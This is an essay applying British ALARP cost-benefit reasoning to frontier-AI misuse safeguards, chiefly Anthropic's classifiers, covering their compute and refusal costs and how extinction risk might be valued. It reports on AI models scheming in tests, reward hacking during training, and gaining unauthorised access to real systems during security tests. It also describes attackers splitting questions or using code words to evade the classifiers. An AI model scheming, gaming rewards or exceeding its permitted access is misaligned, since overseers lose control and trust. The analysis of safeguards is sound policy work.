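When measurements are missing, analysts often turn to expert opinion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries in three rounds in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds and can revise their own. For each of 24 risks, experts with relevant knowledge divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophe, included outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

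If companies and governments carried on as before, the experts on average saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe from 18 of the 24 risks. With "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks, their average estimates still stayed above 5% for all 24 and above 10% for five. Those five were dangerous AI capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and the centralisation of power (11%).

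The estimate for weapons and cyberattacks fell from 21% to 12% between the two scenarios, but a developer cannot count that drop as the benefit of its own safeguards. The survey did not specify the safeguards, so each expert may have imagined a different set of measures, and it did not ask which measures would work. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not as calibrated frequencies. They also warn against combining the 24 figures into a probability that at least one catastrophe will happen, because the catastrophes are probably correlated.

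The experts may also be too pessimistic. People who volunteer for such a survey may worry more than their colleagues, and specialists often give higher probabilities for extreme outcomes than forecasters with a record of accuracy. Forecasting tournaments have put the probability between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, though for much larger catastrophes, with 800 million deaths in one definition. Predictions for both groups in the novice trial were also too high. Before the results were known, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the people with AI would complete the core sequence, against 12% of those without, but the gap between the groups did not appear.

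The survey still makes it hard for a developer to dismiss the risk as too small to examine, though it doesn't help in choosing between classifiers and identity checks. A 12% chance over five years is about 1 in 40 a year. Even if the experts had overstated the risk a hundredfold, the true figure would be about 1 in 4,000 a year, which is above HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for a major industrial accident. The comparison is loose, because HSE's limit applies to one site, while the survey's catastrophes could be purely financial and come from the whole AI industry.

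### Deciding how much more to test

With inputs this uncertain, a developer has to decide when further testing is worth the expense. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025), written partly by people from HSE, addresses this question for engineering companies that rely on complex models. Its example is an image-recognition model that looks for defects in X-rays of welds.

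They compare three ways of checking the welds. A human inspector, assumed never to make a mistake, can check every image at £350 each. The model can check the images alone, or the inspector can check only those where the model predicts one of the two more serious defects. They tested the model on 246 images, converted its errors into a range of probabilities, and added up the expected costs of inspection, repair and failure. For a sound weld, the combined method is cheapest, at about £44. For a cracked weld, the inspector is much cheaper, at £1,350 including the repair against about £3,441, because a missed crack can lead to an expensive failure. If the three types of defect are equally common, the combined method is cheaper overall once about 84.5% of the welds are sound.

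More testing is valuable only if it could change which method the company chooses. For 100 images of welds with one kind of defect, the researchers calculate that perfect knowledge of the model's reliability would be worth at most £5,107. They treat the risk as "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) once further testing costs more than it saves, which is ordinary cost-benefit analysis with a disproportion factor of 1. With a factor of 2, the company would have to spend up to £10,214 if all the savings counted as safety benefits.

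The same reasoning can help an AI developer decide whether to pay for another trial with novices. Suppose the classifiers would pass the cost test if they prevented 18 deaths a year but fail it if they prevented four. A trial that could distinguish between these cases would be very valuable. If the classifiers would pass at either figure, the developer should install them without waiting for the result.

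The rest of the method is harder to transfer to frontier models. The welding model sorts images into four known categories, and an engineer can check its answers against the actual welds. People can use a frontier model for almost anything, and the main danger comes from what strangers do with its answers. Di Francesco and colleagues consider the risk to a company that relies on a model's output, which is closer to the position of an employer using AI than to a developer's.

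### Loss of control

Even the invented table is hard to fill in when the danger is that a model escapes human control. An analyst has no human attackers whose attempts can be counted, has no earlier rate of such catastrophes without AI, and cannot run a randomised trial of the outcome. Saeri and colleagues list misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend, among the risks that lack historical rates on which to base an estimate.

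Developers can measure how often a model misbehaves in tests. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites work on scheming by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. A model schemes when it covertly pursues aims of its own. A new training method cut the frequency of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. This drop looks like the 90% in the invented example, but it was measured in tests. To turn it into a reduction in risk, a developer would need to know how often scheming leads to disaster, and whether a model that behaves well in a test will also do so in use.

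Most safety cases about such risks therefore argue in words about how likely a model is to misbehave. Feakins and colleagues accept this as a legitimate method in safety engineering, but they see a further problem with severity. If there is even a tiny chance that a model will cause human extinction, the harm can appear infinite, and so can the risk. They suggest using ALARP to address this, because it lets a developer stop when further reductions would be grossly disproportionate. This does not work as it stands, because any finite cost divided by an infinite benefit is zero, so no measure that reduced the chance of extinction even slightly could be grossly disproportionate. A developer would have to put a finite value on the harm before applying the test.

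## Measuring what a safeguard costs

A safeguard against misuse can require extra computation, delay users, refuse harmless requests and weaken the model. It also takes up engineers' time and may stop other work. Anthropic has published detailed figures on several of these effects for its classifiers, the same kind of safeguard as in the hypothetical example.

### Anthropic's first classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two language models that screen a larger one. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the larger model's answer as it is written and can cut it off partway. The researchers trained both on examples that a language model had generated from a "constitution", a written list of what is permitted, such as explaining school chemistry, and what is forbidden, such as helping to purify restricted chemicals.

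Outside testers attacked the prototype for more than 3,000 hours without finding a technique that worked on all ten test questions, but the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The researchers then expanded the list of permitted topics, adjusted the thresholds and switched to smaller classifiers. The improved version refused about 1.74% of traffic and did better against a sample of the same attacks, although the testers had not attacked it directly.

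The paper's main cost figures come from a third version, which covered only chemical weapons. It blocked 95% of a large set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

The researchers estimated the 23.7% by averaging the length of 1,000 real exchanges and applying Anthropic's public prices for models of each size. The estimate matches the true cost of computation only if Anthropic's profit margins are similar across its models. The average request was about 32 times as long as the average answer, so nearly all the classifiers' computation went to processing requests. A service with short questions and long answers would have a different overhead.

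The refusal figure comes from 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, so it amounts to 19 extra refusals. Anthropic said the increase was not statistically significant, but a sample this small cannot rule out a somewhat larger increase.

The classifiers also affect chemists much more than the average user. Of 1,000 chemistry conversations from a public collection, the model refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase in refusals they caused in ordinary traffic. The classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad academic test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes for the same level of protection, so a developer can reduce false refusals by paying for more computation.

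Sharma and colleagues also tried using an ordinary Claude model as the classifier, with instructions but no special training. Every variant needed more computation and refused more ordinary conversations than the trained classifiers did. A developer that based its estimate on one of these designs would overstate the sacrifice the safeguard requires.

### How the cost fell in a year

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes a system that needs much less computation. Attackers had learned to split a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces, or to have the model answer in code words. To counter this, the researchers first built an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. It was harder to fool but took 50% more computation to run than the older pair of classifiers.

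They then reduced the computation in two steps. First, a small classifier screened everything and passed about 10% of the traffic to a larger one. Later they replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the protected model already computes as it writes. For one mid-sized open-weight model, they calculate that a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had found earlier, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, that probes could perform about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the protected model.

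| System | Computation (older pair = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The computation column compares the safeguards with each other, not with the model they protect. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final system at roughly 1% of the computation used to run the model, if applied to the traffic of Claude Opus 4. That is far below 23.7%, but the two percentages are for different protected models, and the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to a model that uses more computation. The table allows a better comparison, showing a 29-fold fall from the older pair. The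 40-fold reduction in the paper's abstract is measured from the exchange classifier, which uses more computation than the older pair.

Refusals fell by less than Anthropic's announcement suggests. The reported 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, compares an increase in refusals across 5,000 conversations with the share of all queries that the system flagged in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the paper's own comparison, the older pair of classifiers refused 0.073% of queries, so the drop was about a third. The final system refused slightly more than the version before it, and almost all the improvement was in reduced computation.

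The 0.05% includes any harmful requests that the system correctly flagged, so the rate of false refusals is lower. But on a service handling a billion queries a year, 0.05% would still be 500,000 blocked requests.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) appeared in the proceedings of ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, but outsiders cannot repeat its measurements of refusals because they used Anthropic's private traffic. All the paper's researchers worked at Anthropic, which had an interest in reporting low costs for its safeguard. The paper's figures are therefore useful evidence against a competitor that calls classifiers unaffordable, but weaker evidence that users lose little. A developer defending its refusal to use classifiers would have the opposite interest, and might base its estimate on an inefficient design.

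A fall this large can reverse the result of the British test. If the older classifiers cost 100 times the value of the risk they removed, and the benefit stayed the same, a 29-fold fall in cost would bring the ratio down to about 3.5, well below the disproportion factor of 10 in HSE's chemical plant example. Under that factor, a developer could have justified refusing the classifiers in January 2025 but breached its duty by still refusing them a year later. It would need to date any refusal based on cost and reconsider it when a cheaper version appeared.

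### False refusals in biology and cybersecurity

A safeguard's burden can rise again when a more capable model needs stricter protection. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because its tests had shown that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. When the classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to a less capable model, now Claude Opus 5. The user still gets an answer, so this "fallback" is less of a burden than an outright refusal.

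In August 2026, Anthropic introduced a retrained classifier that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. People asking about symptoms or lab results benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development.

The 85% figure is hard to convert into a cost because Anthropic did not give the number of fallbacks before or after the change. Anthropic said the new classifier still generally caught dangerous requests, but did not give the rate at which it missed them. If it now misses more of them, part of the apparent saving comes from weaker protection.

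Anthropic accepted the false refusals because the alternative was to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. The first classifier was a heavy burden on biologists compared with an unprotected release. But releasing the model with that classifier, rather than delaying it, gave everyone else access sooner and deprived biologists of little they would otherwise have had.

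A test of other Claude models suggests that caution does not have to cause frequent false refusals. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper proposing a specialised screening system for AI agents that design genetic sequences, had three models assess toxins and harmless sequences.

| Model | Toxins it refused to assess | Harmless sequences it refused to assess |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
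| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many toxins as Sonnet 5, with less than a fifth as many false refusals. But this was one narrow task, and refusing to assess a toxin only roughly indicates how well a model would resist an attacker. The results also do not separate refusals by a classifier from refusals the model learned in training. The researchers had their own screening system to promote, which gave them a reason to look for weaknesses in general-purpose models.

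In cybersecurity, defenders often need what attackers need, such as code that exploits a flaw, to test their own systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company's generally released models have classifiers to block malware development and exploit writing. Outside evaluators and some early-access partners get versions with weaker safeguards to test the models' abilities or do defensive work. The post does not give a false refusal rate for cyber requests.

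Such exemptions reduce false refusals by giving up some protection. In incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The company had deliberately left the cyber safeguards off for those tests, and a misconfigured test environment let the models reach the internet. A developer that uses exemptions to reduce its classifiers' false refusals therefore has to count the cost of vetting and monitoring the people it exempts.

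### Delay and lost capability

Delay is less well documented than computation or refusals. Sharma and colleagues required low delay, so they designed their output classifier to check each token as it appeared, which spared users from waiting for the whole answer. A different design was slightly more accurate in their tests, but they rejected it because it made checking each token harder.

Continuous checking also let some harmful material through. In a test on 10,000 answers to attempted jailbreaks, 117 revealed harmful information before the classifier stopped them. Holding every answer until the classifier had checked all of it would prevent this, but every user would have to wait. A developer that reports no noticeable delay may have accepted weaker protection instead.

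Classifiers do not change the protected model, so a user whose request passes gets the answer the model would have given without them. Attackers who disguise their requests to evade the classifiers, however, can get much worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues tested two kinds of disguise on Claude Opus 4 using difficult science questions, and its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. This loss counts as a benefit of the safeguard because it makes the model less useful to attackers who get past the classifiers.

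Safeguards that change a model's training, such as filtering the data for an open-weight model, could make the model worse for everyone. In *Claude Opus 5*, a review of that model's system card, the blogger thezvi writes that Anthropic partly avoided training it in skills relevant to cyberattacks and biological threats. The model still improved substantially on its predecessor in general use. This makes a large general loss less plausible, but to measure any loss, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 5 with an otherwise identical model that had received the missing training.

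Even a direct comparison reveals only the losses that researchers test for. In an experiment where Claude devised ways to correct misbehaviour in AI models, Anthropic rejected a method only if it damaged one of a limited set of abilities chosen in advance. The company acknowledged that the methods it accepted might have damaged other abilities.

### Engineering time and paused work

Safeguards also take people away from other work. In early April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved from model training to safeguards and security, and the product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their previous work.

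The company also interrupted training several times during 2026:

- In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview, after the model had learned to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly.
- In April it froze changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for about a month. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and reinstated them only after repairs.
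- After the summer's security incidents, it paused the riskier training environments for new models for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August.

Anthropic said the last of these pauses gave it time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated systems in which models run, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Monitoring can cause further interruptions. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's new tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour by a model and automatically trigger a pause if nobody resolves the alert in that time. An unresolved false alarm could therefore leave expensive computers idle.

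Anthropic did not publish the cost of any of this. If, for illustration, 150 engineers each cost £300,000 a year and spent three months on the work, their time would cost about £11 million. The postponed features might be worth much more, but a three-month delay loses the developer roughly three months of income from them, and only that loss should count as a sacrifice.

Charging the whole £11 million to safeguards against misuse would also be wrong, because some of the work improved reliability and privacy, and some protected Anthropic's own property from theft. A developer applying the test should count only the additional spending a safeguard requires, and spread any one-off expense over the years the protection will last.

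### The cost in the hypothetical example

The hypothetical developer spends £2 billion a year on computation to run its model for users. Its classifiers would add 5%:

£2 billion × 5% = £100 million a year

The 5% is illustrative, like the other inputs, but it lies between Anthropic's two published figures. The choice of design makes a large difference to the result:

| Overhead | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
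| 23.7%, as in the 2025 paper | £474 million |
| **5%, as in the example** | **£100 million** |
| 1%, as Anthropic claims for the later system | £20 million |

The percentage applies only to the cost of serving users, so the developer would overstate the expense by also applying it to the computation for training new models. The £100 million excludes engineering time and delay. It also excludes the harm to people whose legitimate requests the classifiers block, which may or may not belong in the sum.

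The developer can check this estimate much more easily than the estimate of 18 deaths a year it is compared with. Anthropic measured its later system in a "shadow deployment", running the classifiers on a month of real traffic without letting them block anything. The hypothetical developer could do the same to learn how much extra computation the classifiers need and how many requests they would block before deciding whether they were too expensive.

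## Deciding whose losses count as cost

When a classifier blocks a biologist's legitimate question, the developer loses little, but the biologist may lose a day's work. In its checklist for inspectors, HSE accepts only costs that the duty-holder itself incurs and excludes costs to members of the public. On the other side of the comparison, it counts safety benefits to workers, the public and the wider community. For a safeguard on an AI model, HSE's rules would work roughly as follows:

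| Effect of the safeguard | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Extra computation and staff | Counts |
| Sales lost because the model is less useful | Count, less the cost of serving those customers |
| Refunds to users whom the safeguard wrongly blocks | Count |
| Time that blocked users waste | Does not count |
| Less staff time spent investigating misuse | Deducted from the cost |
| Income that arrives later than planned | Only the cost of the delay counts |
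| The developer's shortage of money | Does not count |

The developer cannot count the extra expense of a deluxe safeguard if a standard one would work as well. HSE deducts savings such as lower running costs and avoided damage from the cost of a measure. But in *Reducing risks, protecting people*, it says not to deduct gains from a better commercial reputation, and to deduct lower insurance premiums only if the insurer ties the reduction directly to the measure. A developer whose classifiers attract cautious corporate customers therefore need not subtract the resulting profit from the classifiers' cost.

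Whether an item counts as a lower cost or a higher benefit also matters, because the disproportion factor multiplies only the benefit. With a factor of 10, an extra £1 million of safety benefit raises the maximum the developer must spend by £10 million, while a saving of £1 million raises it by only £1 million.

### Lost sales and lost value

HSE's example of a continuing loss of output is a new guard that makes a machine less efficient. *Internal guidance on cost benefit analysis (CBA)* (2016), from Britain's rail regulator, ORR, has a closer parallel to AI. It allowed a train operator to count the revenue it lost because a safety measure slowed its trains, but not passengers' inconvenience or their spending on other transport, unless the operator bore the cost itself, for example by paying compensation. ORR later withdrew this guidance because several overlapping guides could confuse the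 industry.

Suppose a chemist pays £20 a month for a model that is worth £100 a month to her. Economists call the £80 difference consumer surplus. If a safeguard makes the model useless to her and she cancels, the developer counts the lost £20, minus what it saves on computation, but not her lost £80. If she keeps paying for the weakened model, the developer counts nothing, although she is worse off. If she switches to an equally good competitor, the developer counts the lost £20, although she has lost almost nothing.

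When a model is free, revenue is an especially poor guide to what users lose from a safeguard. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists the benefits of releasing a model's weights as outside scrutiny, research, wider adoption and a broader distribution of power. Hardly any of these benefits appear in the developer's accounts. If filtering the training data made an open-weight model worse at chemistry, the developer might lose no sales, and the filter would appear to cost almost nothing under HSE's rules.

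### Ability to pay

HSE disregards the duty-holder's size and finances, and the project's financial viability, to give companies "a level playing field". ORR's *Assessing whether risks on Britain's railways have been reduced SFAIRP* (2022) takes the same position. On this approach, a start-up cannot use its losses as a reason to refuse classifiers, and a rich company does not have to accept a grossly disproportionate cost just because it can afford to.

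A developer's size can still affect the result by changing the risk. A safeguard with a fixed cost may prevent less harm at a developer with few users, and so have a higher ratio of cost to benefit. But that developer would have to show that its model posed less risk, since a few dangerous users could matter more than millions of harmless ones.

In *R (WCRC) v ORR*, the High Court agreed with the rail regulator that safety requirements cannot vary with an operator's ability to pay (Thornton, 2023). West Coast Railway Company, which runs heritage trains, wanted an exemption from a ban on hinged doors without central locking. It first estimated the cost of complying at £3 million, then at £7 million including lost revenue, about seven times its average annual profit. The court also found the £7 million unproven. Other operators had fitted their locks in January and February to limit lost revenue,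 and the company's best-known service ran only in summer.

The ruling is indirect authority for AI because the case concerned a statutory ban, not the test of reasonable practicability. Thornton also accepted that affordability might be relevant to the company's separate claim that the regulator had interfered with its property rights. The regulator was willing to give operators more time to fit the locks, but did not treat their cost as a sufficient reason to go without them. A competitor that had fitted the locks complained that West Coast could run more cheaply without them.

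### Delayed releases and the oil field

HSE distinguishes output that a company loses from output that it postpones. If an oil platform stops while engineers install a safety measure, the oil stays in the field and the company can sell it later. The company may count any extra running costs and the interest on the delayed income as costs of the measure, but not the value of the oil. This rule applies when the plant's life depends on how long it operates rather than on its age.

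Suppose a developer delays a model by three months to finish its classifiers. It expects the model to earn £100 million a month for a year. If all the income simply arrives three months late, the developer can count interest on £1.2 billion. At 3.5% a year, the minimum rate in HSE's checklist for discounting future costs, this comes to about £10.5 million:

£1.2 billion × 3.5% × ¼ year = £10.5 million

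But if a successor will replace the model on a fixed date, the developer loses three months of sales altogether. The loss is £300 million minus what it would have spent on serving customers, and may be more than 20 times the interest.

A frontier model probably resembles the second case more than the oil field, because newer models soon make it obsolete. Competitors may also win customers during the delay and keep them. But some of the income could arrive later if customers wait or the successor is delayed too. A developer that claims the whole £300 million should have to support that figure with evidence, such as how quickly sales of its earlier models fell when better ones appeared.

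HSE also expects a company whose case against a measure relies heavily on lost output to show that it could not reduce the loss by doing the work during planned downtime. A developer can often build and test classifiers while the model is still in training. If it waited until the model was ready to sell, much of the lost income would result from poor scheduling and would not be a necessary cost of the safeguard.

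### The case for counting users' losses

Passenger Focus, which represented rail passengers, objected to counting third parties' benefits but not their costs. ORR's *Internal Guidance on Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA)* (2008) records the reply that the legal test compares the duty-holder's net costs with the safety benefits to society. This explains how the regulator reads the test, but not why the test should exclude passengers' lost time.

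The objection is stronger for general-purpose models because the same ability can be both useful and dangerous. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a model that could help scientists develop medicines and terrorists develop toxins. If a safeguard blocks both uses, it may delay a treatment. The patients who would have benefited may never have used the model, so a survey of its users would miss their loss. A safeguard might also deny a hospital help in finding flaws in its computer systems, while the developer would lose only the hospital's subscription.

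Restrictions can also harm some groups more than others. *Position Paper* (2024) argues that limits on access could prevent some groups from developing new applications without reducing risk much. If developers restricted fine-tuning, which adapts a model by training it further, speakers of languages the model handles badly might be unable to improve it. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* (2024) adds that safety researchers with too little access may take longer to make future models safer.

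A regulator that ignored all these losses could require a safeguard that did more harm than good. The developer might have little reason to object, particularly if its users could not switch to another provider.

### The case against

The developer would usually make the estimate and would benefit from a high one. An inspector can check a bill for computation or a fall in sales, but not what millions of people would have been willing to pay above the price. The risk estimate is uncertain too, but adding a second uncertain figure that the developer has reason to inflate would make it easier to refuse safeguards.

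Developers also tend to describe the benefits of AI as a whole, but the relevant loss from a safeguard is the difference between what users get with it and what they would get without it. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind says it expects the benefits of artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI as capable as people across most intellectual tasks, to outweigh the risks if developers take proper precautions. It hopes for higher living standards and faster scientific progress. A classifier that blocks one query in 2,000 does not deprive the world of those benefits. Google DeepMind aims to block only misuse, so that legitimate uses can continue.

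A further objection to counting users' gains against a safeguard is that it would be unfair. A more permissive model mainly benefits its users and the developer's shareholders, but a biological attack could kill people who had never used it. If users' gains counted, enough small conveniences could justify leaving strangers exposed to a preventable danger. If those gains are excluded, the company that creates the risk has to justify it by the sacrifice the company itself would make to reduce it.

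Claims about the wider economy raise similar problems. West Coast said its closure would cost the wider community £50 million, about seven times its estimate of its own losses. Thornton held that because the company had failed to provide the safety evidence the regulator required, it could not complain that the regulator had disregarded its other arguments. She did not decide whether a loss to the wider community could ever justify an exemption.

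HSE leaves some wider effects to the government. It says a railway operator need not consider whether higher fares would push people into cars, which are more dangerous, because the operator controls only its fares and cannot judge the overall effect. The government, however, may properly consider this. A similar division would let a developer leave users' losses out of its calculation, while the government considered them when deciding which safeguards to require by law. This would protect users only if the government did consider those losses.

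### The comparison with medical devices

Medical device law weighs the benefit to the patient. EU rules require manufacturers to reduce risk as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. If extra shielding made a pacemaker safer but shortened its battery life, the manufacturer would have to consider the additional operations patients would need.

Deciding whose losses count is easier for a pacemaker than for a frontier model because a pacemaker has a stated medical purpose. Researchers can measure its benefits and side effects in the same patients, largely in terms of health. The patient who accepts the risk also expects the benefit and can discuss both with a doctor.

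People use frontier models for everything from homework to drug research, and no clinical trial could add up the value of all those uses. The people at risk from a model's misuse have not agreed to that risk and may gain nothing from the model. The medical approach would suit a narrower product better. If a developer sold a version only to vetted laboratories for designing vaccines, a regulator could measure how much a safeguard slowed that work. Even then, people outside the laboratories would bear much of the risk of misuse.

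### How users' losses can reverse the result

A hypothetical filter for chemistry questions, separate from the biological classifiers, would prevent £10 million of expected harm a year. This figure is also invented.

| Item | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Extra computation | 15 |
| Profit lost from cancelled subscriptions | 10 |
| Saving in staff time | −5 |
| **Developer's sacrifice** | **20** |
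| Other losses to users | 90 |
| **Total including users' losses** | **110** |

Under HSE's rules, the ratio of cost to benefit is 20 ÷ 10, or 2. Including users' losses raises it to 11. HSE reports in its principles for cost-benefit analysis that its nuclear inspectors started from a factor of 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. At any factor in that range, the developer would have to install the filter if users' losses are excluded but could refuse if they are included.

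The £90 million is a loss of £45 a year for each of two million users, or less than £4 a month. If the true loss were £39 each, the total would fall to £98 million and the ratio to 9.8, so with a factor of 10 the developer would have to install the filter. A difference of £6 a year in what people say they would pay could therefore decide the case, and the developer would probably commission the survey.

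A regulator could instead assess users' losses separately from the sacrifice. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) does this for a policy of slowing AI development to allow more safety research, reporting the loss of services alongside the reduction in risk without converting one into the other. In one scenario, the policy reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two. The inputs come largely from forecasters' judgements, so the numbers are only illustrative.

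For the chemistry filter, a separate figure of £90 million would give the regulator a reason to look for a design that blocked fewer legitimate questions, such as one that exempted chemists whose identity and employer the developer had checked. HSE's rules would not let the developer accept a higher residual risk merely to spare users inconvenience. But if both designs left the same residual risk, the developer could choose the one that was better for users.

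## Weighing cost against risk when the worst case is extinction

Once a developer knows what a safeguard costs and how much harm it prevents, it has to decide how far the cost may exceed the benefit before the disproportion is gross. The courts have never set a number. HSE notes that they have not even given authoritative guidance on what should determine it, and HSE itself has no algorithm for calculating it.

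### The factors in use

The best-known figures come from HSE's 1987 evidence to the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk. HSE proposed a disproportion factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, it proposed 2 where the risk was low and 10 where it was high. Its inspectors of hazardous installations used similar rules of thumb. In its chemical plant example, HSE considered a factor above 10 unlikely.

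HSE suggests looking at the disproportion factor that others have applied to a comparable hazard or in the same industry. Frontier AI has no such precedents. A nuclear power station is probably the closest comparison, since the main concern in both cases is a rare accident that harms large numbers of the public.

For a developer, the choice between a disproportion factor of 2 and one of 10 depends on whether the risk to the public is low or high. HSE expects the duty-holder to consider both the risk to each individual and the severity of a major accident, and for an AI model these can lead to different conclusions. In the hypothetical biological example, the unprotected model adds 20 expected deaths a year. Spread over the world's population, that is a very low risk for each person, about 1 in 400 million a year. But those deaths come from attacks that each kill 1,000 people and are expected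 once every 50 years. That is a hundred times the frequency that HSE regards as intolerable for an accident killing 50 or more at a major industrial site. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that 10 is a better starting point than 2.

### Completing the classifier example

The developer also needs a value for each death prevented. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* gives £2,264,000 for a fatal injury at work, in 2025 prices. About three-quarters of this represents the loss of life itself, and the rest covers financial costs such as lost output. The example rounds the total down to £2 million.

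HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the government's manual for appraising public spending, explains that such a figure prices a small change in people's chance of dying, not anyone's life. If each of a million people would pay £2 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of dying, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death.

The classifiers prevent 18 expected deaths a year and cost £100 million:

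18 × £2 million = £36 million a year

£100 million ÷ £36 million ≈ 2.8

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the classifiers. At a disproportion factor of 2, the developer would have to spend at most £72 million, so it could refuse to install them. At 3, the Sizewell figure for workers, the limit is £108 million and it must install them. The same is true at 10, where the limit is £360 million. HSE's unrounded value gives a ratio of about 2.5 and the same three results.

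Changing the other inputs can reverse the decision:

| Case | Cost (£m a year) | Benefit (£m a year) | Ratio | At a factor of 2 | At a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 100 | 36 | 2.8 | May refuse | Must install |
| Model multiplies the chance of success by 1.4 instead of 3 | 100 | 7.2 | 13.9 | May refuse | May refuse |
| Uplift from the model ten times smaller | 100 | 3.6 | 27.8 | May refuse | May refuse |
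| Classifiers add 23.7% to computation | 474 | 36 | 13.2 | May refuse | May refuse |
| Classifiers add 1% to computation | 20 | 36 | 0.6 | Must install | Must install |

The multiplier of 1.4 is the central estimate from the trial with novices. A developer that relied on it could nominally justify refusing the classifiers, but the ratio exceeds the limit of 10 by a factor of only 1.4, well within the threefold uncertainty that HSE warns of. Even with a tenth of the uplift, the ratio exceeds the limit by a factor of only 2.8, which is still within that uncertainty. The developer could rely on that result only by showing that its inputs were already cautious.

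For a harm of this size, the choice of factor can determine whether a safeguard is required. In the original case, a regulator that set a factor of 10 for frontier models would require the safeguard, while one that set a factor of 2 would not.

### The same calculation for extinction

Suppose a different safeguard lowers the yearly chance of human extinction by one in a million. For each of the 8.2 billion people alive, this is a small reduction in the risk of death, worth £2 at the value used above:

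8.2 billion × £2 = £16.4 billion a year

This figure does not include any disproportion factor, and it counts only people already born. The valuation is rough because it applies a British average to the whole world, and because HSE's full figure includes financial costs that make little sense if nobody survives to bear them. Using only the human costs in HSE's figure would still give about £14 billion.

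The next table shows how much a company would have to spend each year on safeguards with different effects.

| Reduction in the yearly chance of extinction | Benefit | Limit at a factor of 2 | Limit at a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | £16.4 billion | £33 billion | £164 billion |
| 1 in 100 million | £164 million | £328 million | £1.6 billion |
| 1 in 10 billion | £1.6 million | £3.3 million | £16 million |

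A safeguard costing £100 million a year is compulsory in the first two rows and can be refused in the third, whichever factor the regulator chooses. The factor changes the result only if the safeguard reduces the probability of extinction by between about 1 in 330 million and 1 in 1.6 billion. Nobody can estimate the chance of extinction from an AI model precisely enough to tell those two figures apart, so in practice the decision depends almost entirely on the probability.

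Estimates of rare disasters can differ by far more than the fivefold difference between disproportion factors of 2 and 10, even for a machine that engineers understand well. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100 launches. An equally large disagreement about the probability of extinction would move a safeguard from the first row of the table to well below the second. A developer that wanted to avoid an expensive safeguard would therefore gain much more by arguing for a low probability than for a low disproportion factor.

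### Infinite severity

Some analysts would object to putting any finite figure on extinction. Feakins and colleagues suggest that ALARP eases the problem of seemingly infinite severity, but if the benefit of safeguards is infinite, ALARP gives a developer no point at which to stop adding them.

Treating extinction as an infinite loss also makes it impossible to rank safeguards. A measure that halved the chance of extinction and one that reduced it by a billionth would both have infinite value, so the developer would have no reason to prefer the first.

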